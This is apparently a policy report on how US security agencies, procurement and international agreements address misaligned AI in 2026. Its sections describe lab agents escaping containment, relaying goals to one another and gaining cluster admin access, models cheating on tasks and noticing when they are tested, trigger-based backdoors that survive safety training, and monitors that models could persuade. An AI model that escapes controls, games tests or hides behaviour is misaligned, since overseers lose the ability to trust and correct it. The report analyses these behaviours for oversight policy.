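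California has one of the few relevant reporting duties. Its 2025 transparency law gives large developers 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could argue that most of the summer's break-ins fell outside both descriptions.

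### The October 2026 practices

In mid-October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set.

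"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies do not treat an agent obeying a command that a hacker hid in a web page, or a secret trigger that someone planted in a model, as the primary cause of a control incident. The Chinese spying campaign that used Claude Code in 2025 would not count either, because people chose the targets. The Hugging Face break-in fits the definition because the order one OpenAI agent gave another came from neither an operator nor an adversary.

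The definition helps catch problems early because a control incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The message of 12 May, between agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, could have qualified if it was judged significant. The agencies also define a near-miss, in which something could easily have gone wrong but didn't. The press release from NSA (2026) describes control incidents more loosely, as having "real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that relied on the press release might not have recorded the early messages.

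The guidance has ten practices in five stages:

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Limiting and shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
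| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Sharing information publicly |

Much of the detailed advice is ordinary computer security that treats the AI agent as an insider. Companies should give an agent only the access it needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list and be able to stop it quickly. They should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Other advice is specific to AI, such as limiting agents' communication with one another and watching for any way a model could copy its weights or run unmonitored.

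Several practices closely match what went wrong at OpenAI. One team saw the start of the problem in late May, when it noticed the agents' messages, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not grasp its significance. The second practice includes clear criteria for scoring incidents, which might have got the warning to those leaders. The seventh practice would have applied when OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and restarted its hacking tests, after which the agents got back onto the internet.

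Johnson adds that the agencies want senior executives to hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart work. The agencies also caution companies against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

This is the clearest evidence that American security agencies are taking up misalignment. The NSA exists to deal with foreign adversaries, yet it has endorsed a definition that leaves them out. The guidance also covers training and internal testing, which most national-security tools miss. The guidance was not purely a reaction to the summer's headlines. More than 400 people had already attended a NIST workshop on 14 May that dealt with malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST now plans to update its general incident-response guidelines and explore new resources for model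 developers.

All ten practices are voluntary, though, including the ninth, so a company that waited three months to tell a government about a breach would be ignoring official advice but not breaking any rule in the guidance. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a stricter system, in which developers would have to notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident and the agency could demand information about the cause.

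That proposal defines an incident as an event that weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case", a document that developers would write before releasing a model to the public. OpenAI would have had no such document for a prototype it never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement might have triggered the duty to report, but a break-in by the prototype alone might not have. A reporting law for misalignment would have to cover internal models explicitly.

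The agencies have also left severity scoring for future work, so for now each company decides how serious its own incidents are. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does recommend that developers work with the people affected and set up a channel for outsiders to report problems, but a victim cannot make a developer do either.

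None of the ten headings concerns how developers train their models. The agencies prudently assume that agents will sometimes misbehave, and concentrate on limiting the damage. They set no standard for how well a model should behave before a company gives it more access.

Voluntary guidance can gain force in other ways. A court might use it to decide whether a company had been careless, an insurer might require companies to follow it, and a government buyer could write it into a contract.

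### Assessors inside the companies

METR was able to investigate the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI invited it. According to Johnson, METR president Chris Painter told Congress that nondisclosure agreements limit what its researchers can discuss, although they may publish some findings, such as those on potentially catastrophic risks.

Both leading developers have since given assessors more access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

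Government testers examine a model around the time of its release, using secret material that METR will never see. But much of the evidence about misalignment is found by following a model through training and watching how staff use it, and none of the announced arrangements puts officials inside a company for months at a time to do this. The private assessors are also freer to publish than CAISI has been since June.

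METR's assessors are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but bank examiners have more authority. They work for the government, have a legal right to inspect the bank's records, and cannot be removed by a bank that dislikes their findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR.

Critics quoted by Johnson ask why the companies depend on a few little-known nonprofits when experienced security firms are available. Security firms would be the better choice for tracing an intruder through a network, and OpenAI hired one for that. But they have less experience working out why a model was inclined to intrude, which is what METR and Redwood studied.

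Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) proposed that defence, intelligence and standards agencies get better at testing for themselves whether models are reliable and governable. Officials with this skill would make better use of access to training records than officials who had only run hacking tests.

### Is containment enough?

Many security specialists think established methods can handle most of the danger. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, quotes several of them. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, says companies can monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect strange behaviour, though this sacrifices some capability and speed. Anthropic's chief executive had warned that a swarm of agents might soon take over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre,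 objected that the warning did not explain how the agents would break in, persist or escape the police.

The summer's incidents give this view considerable support. Better isolation would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic's four cases depended on a configuration mistake. Containment also works without a theory of the model's goals. Woodward and Rogoyski add that any organisation can practise it on its own systems, without owning a frontier model. Security agencies already have expertise in containment, but not yet in training models to behave.

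Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, goes further. He puts the chance of Anthropic's best models escaping to run "in the wild" at zero, because they need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist essentially only in data centres. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which a model hides on thousands of home computers, but it is less reassuring about the data centres themselves. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. A model running there without monitoring would have had suitable hardware and no need to escape, which is presumably why the October guidance mentions that possibility.

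Containment also depends on alignment. Agents produce far too much activity for people to read, so, as Painter told Congress, other AI systems now do much of the monitoring. If those systems share the flaws of the models they watch, or can be persuaded by them, the monitoring may fail when it matters most. OpenAI's agents were already picking up goals from one another.

The main reply to the security specialists is that containment restricts what a model does without changing its tendencies. OpenAI closed off one route in early July, and its agents found another within days because they were still looking for ways to cheat. Each repair has to hold against the next model, which will probably be better at finding gaps. OpenAI evidently accepts that both containment and alignment work are necessary, since after the incident it strengthened its isolation and put more effort into alignment training.

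Containment would have been enough for the incidents of 2026 if the companies had done it well. It will cover less of the problem as companies give agents more authority. An agent that writes a company's code or runs its experiments has legitimate access to both, so it could deliberately do safety research badly without crossing a boundary or setting off an alarm. AISI's sabotage test checks for that kind of harm, but the October guidance doesn't require developers to run a similar one.

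## What can defence procurement demand of developers?

A government buyer can make voluntary guidance a condition of purchase. The Defense Department could refuse to buy AI from any developer that ignored the October 2026 practices on misbehaving agents, and it probably wouldn't need a new law. But procurement rules bind only developers that want the business, since any developer that dislikes the terms can decline to sell.

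### Regulating by contract

Anthropic's years as a military supplier show how a buyer sets conditions at each stage of a purchase. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made many of the details public in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

A company needs a security clearance before it can support classified projects, and Anthropic's took 18 months of vetting. Claude needed a separate authorisation for use on government cloud systems. Whenever Anthropic delivers a new model, the department and the cloud companies that host it test its security and its responses to realistic prompts. Anthropic answers their questions but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

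Contract terms govern how the department may use the model and what the supplier may change. The government can end a contract for default, when the supplier has broken its terms, or for convenience, when it no longer wants the product. In serious cases it can exclude the supplier from future work.

| Condition | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Facility clearance | The company's cleared sites and staff |
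| Cloud authorisation | The purchased system |
| Tests before acceptance | The purchased system, one version at a time |
| Terms on use and later changes | The purchased system |
| Termination | The company's contract |
| Exclusion as a supply-chain risk | All the company's products, at least in sensitive military systems |

Half of these conditions apply only to the purchased system, which may differ from what the developer sells or uses elsewhere. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a separate line of models for national-security customers. Officials could test Claude Gov flawlessly and still learn very little about a prototype in training at the same company.

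Procurement rules can also cover a supplier's work outside its government contracts. A 1965 executive order, for example, barred large federal contractors from discriminating in employment throughout the company, not just on government projects. A similar clause could require an AI supplier to report serious incidents involving its internal models, or to admit outside assessors. But such rules can disappear quickly, as the 1965 order did when President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his second day back in office.

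An executive order that Trump signed on 20 November 2026 also applies to contractors generally, though its purpose is not safety. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, which appears alongside the law firm's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), contractors must immediately tell the White House when Congress asks about their dealings with the executive branch, and must withhold communications that officials consider privileged. If senators asked a developer about its safety tests with the Pentagon, the White House would hear about the request and could restrict the answer.

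### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could neither see the department's prompts nor enforce these limits technically, so they existed only in the written terms.

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

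On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security.

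Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a draft contract.

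Congress created the supply-chain power in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of military systems. The law defines the risk as an "adversary" subverting a system, and the department's 2012 instructions mention foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic has no access to a model once the department has deployed it, and the government later conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining concern was that officials did not trust the company.

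Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had invoked two laws, and the courts reached opposite results:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | The 2010 power over military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
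| Main ruling | 27 August: illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, without due process | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Anthropic won on most claims | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar its use in defence work. The California court ruled against the broader measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

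Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As of 20 November, the full court had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse expects a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

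### Did the Pentagon penalise caution?

A supplier usually helps a customer by warning that its product is unfit for a particular job. Anthropic warned the government that its AI was unfit for autonomous warfare, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor.

The Pentagon has a reasonable case for refusing Anthropic's terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the department and decline its business, but argues that vendor control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that the department call in real time to request an exception to a limit. A commander under attack can't be expected to do that. There is also a strong democratic argument for leaving such decisions to an elected government and its courts instead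 of a company.

That argument justifies choosing another supplier, but not applying a designation meant for saboteurs. The California court agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier, and Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

The appeals court's reasoning could discourage some safety work. The majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing authorised tasks. Every developer can shape what its models will refuse to do, and doing so is a large part of alignment training. If officials regard that ability as a threat only when a company has publicly objected to some use, a developer can avoid suspicion by keeping its objections private.

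Yet the department did not always punish caution. It granted Anthropic its clearance and a contract while both limits were in force. According to press reports cited in the California ruling, the NSA was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April, weeks after the designation. The government evidently still wanted the models of a cautious developer, but it would not accept contractual limits on lawful use or, if the California court is right, public criticism. (The Commerce Department's export order against Anthropic in June was a separate matter.)

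### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, turned parts of the dispute into general policy. It also replaced President Biden's memorandum NSM-25. The White House text requires the AI that defence and intelligence agencies adopt to have four properties:

- **Reliability:** it performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness:** it maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended conditions.
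- **Steerability:** people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability:** people can monitor what it does and what results, and correct it when necessary.

Steerability is close to alignment, and controllability is nearly the opposite of loss of control. Of the national-security rules discussed so far, this one comes closest to requiring that a model be aligned. But the memorandum doesn't set a minimum standard for any of the four. The model is also steered toward the buyer's objectives, so a perfectly steerable model could still do terrible things if the buyer told it to.

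Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, differ in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* on how much has changed. Nguyen notes that Biden's policy relied on voluntary tests through a civilian standards body, whereas NSPM-11 brings testing into the security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. Horowitz sees mostly continuity, and worries that few people trust this administration to apply the memorandum's promises of accountability. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) describes the memorandum's commitments to civil liberties as lip service.

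The memorandum set two main deadlines:

| Due date | Work ordered |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | An update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons |
| 3 September 2026 | A governance policy for AI in national-security systems, and a classified annex |
| 3 September 2026 | A plan for computing resources, including an AI test range |
| 3 October 2026 | Faster purchasing of advanced models from several vendors |
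| 3 October 2026 | A joint strategy on AI risk, with baseline security practices |
| 3 October 2026 | Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI |

There was no public sign of the new weapons directive by early December. Agencies may have met other deadlines without the public knowing, since the annex is classified and the testing methods go to White House officials first, with publication only "where appropriate". The Pentagon's rules for AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, but NSPM-11 had not ordered them.

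The delay to the directive matters because the armed forces are not waiting for it. On 30 September, Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth had announced a command to bring together and improve military drone operations. Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A developer and the Pentagon could therefore sign a contract that limits autonomous weapons and understand the limit differently.

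NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts and subcontracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. An agency can grant a waiver for up to a year, for example to keep testing a company's models, but the agency's head must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's lawyers read the provision as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. On its face, it could equally apply to a company that kept delivering unreliable or uncontrollable models, because the same policy covers reliability and controllability.

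### The no-disable clause

Section 2(c) addresses the danger Michael described. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

The wording leaves it unclear whether government approval can excuse all these actions or only modification. Nguyen reads it as covering disabling too, which would mean a contract could let a vendor suspend a model under conditions agreed in advance. If approval covers only modification, only the government may have an off switch.

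The clause has safety advantages. A hacker or a disloyal employee could use a vendor's remote switch, and so could a misaligned model with access to the vendor's systems. Officials also know what operation is under way, and a vendor that doesn't could get people killed by shutting down a system, even for good reasons.

The clause changes little for a model that the government already runs on its own isolated systems, because Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down that copy anyway. It matters more for a service that runs on the vendor's servers. The clause concerns the capability to disable a system, so a vendor's promise not to use that capability might not be enough. The government might need its own copy of the weights, which would be one more copy to guard against theft.

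### Withdrawing a misaligned model

Suppose a developer sells one model to the public and a closely related version to the Pentagon. It then discovers that the model sometimes hides its mistakes in long planning tasks. Under NSPM-11, events might run as follows:

1. The developer withdraws the public version that day.
2. It can't withdraw the military version, so it warns the department. The memorandum doesn't oblige it to do so, though the contract might.
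3. Officials decide whether to suspend the model. They should be able to, since the system must be controllable, but they have no deadline.
4. The developer trains a replacement. Claude models can't be updated like ordinary software, so the department has to test and approve a whole new model.
5. In the meantime, the department keeps using the faulty model, switches to another vendor's, or does without.

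The third step could take longest if relations are bad. Officials who suspect a company of wanting a veto over military operations may see its safety warning as an attempt to exercise one. They would also have to judge the evidence quickly, and much of it might come from training records they had never seen.

The developer could also be slow to discover the fault. Claude Gov's monitoring system records risk scores, but Anthropic can't see them and the system can't intervene. If a fault appeared only in military use, the department would have to notice it and then tell the developer.

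A few additions to the contract would reduce these delays. It could require each side to report serious faults to the other within a day, name an official who can suspend the model immediately, and provide for a second vendor's model as a ready backup. NSPM-11 supports having a backup by directing agencies to bring in models from several vendors. It also defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions, but the unclassified text never uses the term again.

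### How much leverage does the money give?

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, or at most $100 million a year. Anthropic later told the California court that the full set of sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its revenue must be larger than the loss it feared, so even if "multiple" meant only two, the agreement was worth less than 5 per cent of it:

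- $200 million ÷ 2 years = $100 million a year
- $100 million ÷ $2 billion = 5 per cent

The agreement would matter even less to Google, whose parent company had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. A hundred million dollars is less than 0.03 per cent of that. Most leading developers could lose such a contract without much difficulty, which weakens any safety condition attached to it.

The sanctions affected Anthropic's business with other customers, so the potential loss was at least 20 times the annual value of the agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner with a contract worth millions a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government therefore had the most leverage when it threatened a company's business with others. But the California court held that the supply-chain law doesn't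 allow the secretary to order contractors to stop unrelated business with a supplier.

Ordinary procurement has less force, but it may still influence developers that want to work with the government. A developer that spent 18 months obtaining a clearance would not want to lose it. If the department made an independent safety assessment a condition of sale, contractors that build products on a developer's model would want the assessment too.

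### Assessment rules in the defence acts

Congress has used the annual defence acts to make the Pentagon assess AI more systematically. CNAS identifies four relevant sections of the act for fiscal year 2026:

| Section | Subject |
|---|---|
| 224 | National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institutes |
| 1533 | Standard frameworks for assessing AI models in the Defense Department |
| 1535 | A senior committee to develop policy on governing advanced AI |
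| 6603 | Testing standards and facilities for intelligence agencies before they buy AI, including commercial models for classified use |

The act also mandates security requirements for AI the Pentagon acquires. An act of Congress is harder to undo than a presidential memorandum, so these duties are likely to outlast the current administration. As CNAS describes them, though, the sections mostly require agencies to write frameworks and policies. The agencies still have to decide what a model must achieve to pass.

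The act for fiscal year 2027 was still a bill in early December 2026. Nguyen wants it to include the main elements of NSPM-11, the revised rules on autonomous weapons, and money for independent evaluation. He also wants Congress to set the limits on domestic surveillance, instead of leaving the executive branch to interpret "lawful". Those limits would then apply to every vendor's model, and no company would have to negotiate them.

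### Buying a model that might be misaligned

*Off Target*, the CNAS working paper of March 2026, argues that the armed forces need alignment for practical reasons. Until recently, their main problem with AI was its limited capability. As AI systems improve, CNAS expects a lack of trust to limit their use instead. Connecting a planning model to command systems, or giving a hacking model direct internet access, would make it more useful, but only if commanders could rely on it to pursue their aims.

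Military use may also make misalignment more likely to appear. War produces situations that were not in a model's training, and enemies will try to create more of them. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, but a military model may have to keep secrets from some users and help deceive an enemy without learning to deceive its own side.

Acceptance tests can miss harmful behaviour in a model. In some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal features linked to that awareness, the model misbehaved more. In another experiment, researchers trained models to cause harm only in response to a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training didn't remove the harmful behaviour.

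A strict buyer could make matters worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes shows an intent to deceive. If the Pentagon rejected every model whose reasoning contained such a passage, developers would have an incentive to train away the passages without removing the tendency to deceive. CNAS therefore warns agencies against punishing misaligned reasoning when they evaluate models.

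CNAS recommends exercises in which testers assume that the model is working against its operators and check whether the safeguards would stop it. It says agencies using AI for sensitive work should consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that one fault doesn't affect everything and one company's model can check another's. It also wants agencies to support cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets. If these methods worked, procurement requirements could cover training as well as the finished product.

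NSPM-11 calls for several vendors and a test range, but its public text doesn't require an exercise that assumes the model is hostile. Such an exercise would suit the Pentagon, because armed forces already practise against a simulated enemy and wouldn't have to decide whether the model was misaligned.

### How safe is safe enough?

Military engineers had safety standards well before language-model alignment became a concern. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI-safety organisations have weakened those standards by changing the meaning of safety terms, which they call "safety revisionism".

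In traditional engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept from a system in a particular use. Engineers then show that the system stays below that level in a safety case, which covers one application in one setting. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers use "safety case" for general claims, such as that a model will not try to undermine its safeguards, without stating an acceptable failure rate. They object similarly to general benchmarks, since aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design and not aircraft in general.

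They give an example of a proper threshold from industrial safety, where the strictest of four grades allows a system to fail at most 0.01 per cent of the times people need it, and the second-lowest allows up to 1 per cent. A targeting aid that gave a dangerously wrong answer once in 200 uses would meet only the lower of these two grades. An army that used it 1,000 times a day would get about five such answers daily. A buyer can't tell from NSPM-11's requirement of "reliability" whether that is acceptable.

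The criticism of vague standards is convincing, but AI-safety language may not have caused the vagueness, because the Pentagon had its own reasons for moving fast. In its January 2026 strategy, it promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism" on responsible AI. In the dispute that followed, Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare was close to the traditional engineering view, since the company said that a particular system was not reliable enough for a particular use.

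Khlaaf and Myers West also regard many claims about models' intentions and autonomy as speculative. That view was easier to defend in 2025 than after the break-ins of summer 2026. Failure rates from traditional tests are also a poor guide to a model that behaves differently in use than in testing. A purchasing contract could deal with both concerns by setting a maximum failure rate for each defined military use and requiring tests of whether the safeguards would contain a model that was hiding its behaviour.

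## Do these tools help or hinder international coordination?

A Pentagon contract can set terms for a developer in San Francisco but not for one in Beijing. A misaligned system could do harm far from the country that built it, so good rules in one country would not protect its people from accidents elsewhere.

### Why rivals might need an agreement

A careful country can do little alone to reduce the total risk of an AI catastrophe while another country's project remains dangerous. As an invented example, suppose two countries each run an AI project with a 10 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If one country cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, the total falls only to about 11 per cent, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from the other country. If both countries do this, the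 total falls to about 2 per cent.

Fear of falling behind adds to the danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

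An agreement could let both countries slow down together, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary pause because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

### What the tools could contribute

Making the best AI chips depends on companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield argues that their governments could make access to chips a reward for accepting limits on AI. A country couldn't easily avoid the limits by stockpiling chips, because each generation is soon out of date. The offer would give China a way out of the present controls on chips.

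Washington has so far used some of this leverage for purposes other than safety. When it approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, it asked for a share of the revenue, not for safety commitments.

The other tools could help too. Shipment reports and customer checks would give treaty inspectors somewhere to start. Securing model weights would make it worthwhile to limit training to a few supervised developers, since thieves could otherwise spread the models they built. A government with experienced testers would have a better idea of what to ask for in negotiations.

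### Checking a limit on training

Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above 10^27 operations, ten times the American reporting threshold of 2023. Belfield's plan for an international agency and Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a "pause button" suggest how inspectors could check:

1. **Define the limit.** The two governments agree on what counts as a single run, and on how to lower the limit as developers learn to do more with less computing power.
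2. **Register the chips.** Every advanced chip gets a unique identifier, and companies report each transfer from the factory to the data centre to the scrapyard. Belfield would start with six companies, all American or Taiwanese. A treaty with China would also need Huawei and its suppliers.
3. **Make someone responsible.** The last recorded holder has to account for a missing chip.
4. **Check a sample.** Inspectors pick chips at random and confirm that they are where the register puts them, in person or with a timed signal.
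5. **Monitor use.** Declared data centres report how they use their chips, and inspectors open randomly chosen racks to look for tampering.
6. **Search for undeclared sites.** Each country uses satellites and its intelligence services to look for data centres missing from the register.
7. **Respond to violations.** The other members stop supplying chips, or chips with built-in licences slow down when nobody renews them.

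Inspectors could detect a large secret computing run by checking a small random sample of registered chips. Finishing a run of 10^27 operations in 100 days would take about 290,000 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed, or roughly a tenth of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies use. If a government secretly moved a tenth of its registered chips, a random check of 44 would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9^44 ≈ 0.99). If the government spread the run over a year, it would need only about 80,000 chips, and inspectors would have to check about 160 for the same chance of finding one missing.

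The site's power use would also make it hard to hide. Woodward and Rogoyski put the power needs of a 100,000-chip cluster at 130 to 180 megawatts, so 290,000 chips would need roughly 380 to 520 megawatts. The year-long run would need only 100 to 150 megawatts, so its site would be easier to disguise as an ordinary data centre.

The register is the weakest point, because random checks of registered chips can't find unregistered ones. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, more than twice as many as the 100-day run requires. China would have to declare these chips, or inspectors would have to find them, before random checks could be of much use. Inspectors would also have to count the chips Huawei makes in China.

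Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their scheme to income tax, where employers withhold most of the money in advance and auditors look for the rest. Licences on chips would serve as the withholding, but the necessary hardware isn't ready, so a treaty signed soon would have to rely mainly on audits.

### An agency to do the inspecting

Belfield would give this work to an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities for the United Nations. The new agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance, and help countries share in the benefits of AI. Those benefits would give countries without a frontier developer a reason to join.

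A separate Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would provide the penalty. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. This would stop a country from becoming a "compute haven", where developers could train models without supervision.

Critics of the comparison with the IAEA say that governments don't agree about the danger of AI, and that software is harder to inspect than uranium. Belfield replies that testing will produce evidence about the danger, and that frontier training needs enormous physical sites, even though the resulting model is only a file. The second reply is convincing for training, but the comparison fails once a model is trained, because the model can be copied onto a disk, while each additional bomb needs more uranium.

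The nuclear precedent also developed slowly. The IAEA began work in 1957, and its model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s. AI developers are unlikely to wait that long.

Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, fear of Chinese espionage, and China's objections to the chip controls. The controls that would give countries a reason to join therefore also help keep out China, the most important potential member. He argues that his agreement would at least be less hostile than current policy because it offers China a path to relief from the controls.

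### How the tools get in the way

Other governments have reason to doubt that a limit proposed by the United States is about safety, because Executive Order 14409 names "global AI dominance" as a goal. China trails further in hardware than in models, so a ban on larger training runs could look like an attempt to preserve the American lead. American officials could answer this suspicion by accepting the same inspections at home, but they have no domestic register to show an inspector.

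Chip controls also encourage China to build its own supply. Each Chinese chip that replaces an Nvidia chip slightly reduces US leverage in negotiating a treaty and adds to the number of chips that only China can declare under it.

Secrecy also hinders coordination. Two countries can hardly agree on what level of hacking ability is dangerous if one of them keeps its benchmark classified. The NSA can't give the Chinese government test material based on what it knows about Chinese hackers. But much of what governments need to learn about misalignment is less sensitive. An account of how agents escaped from a test would help other developers prevent the same accident without telling them how to build a weapon. The October 2026 American guidance on misbehaving agents is public, so Chinese developers can already use it.

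### What China has said and done

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. The essay is not a commitment, but it weakens the argument that Chinese officials would never take loss of control seriously.

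Beijing proposed its own export restrictions on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The American order against Anthropic, by contrast, cut off foreign users of a service.

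The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, so Beijing could use it to hold back an especially dangerous open-weight model. The commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim, but it could equally use the draft to withhold good models from rivals. Like BIS's rules, the draft covers exports and barely addresses how developers train models at home.

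### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) called them the countries' first AI dialogue, though officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. At the White House on 24 September, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

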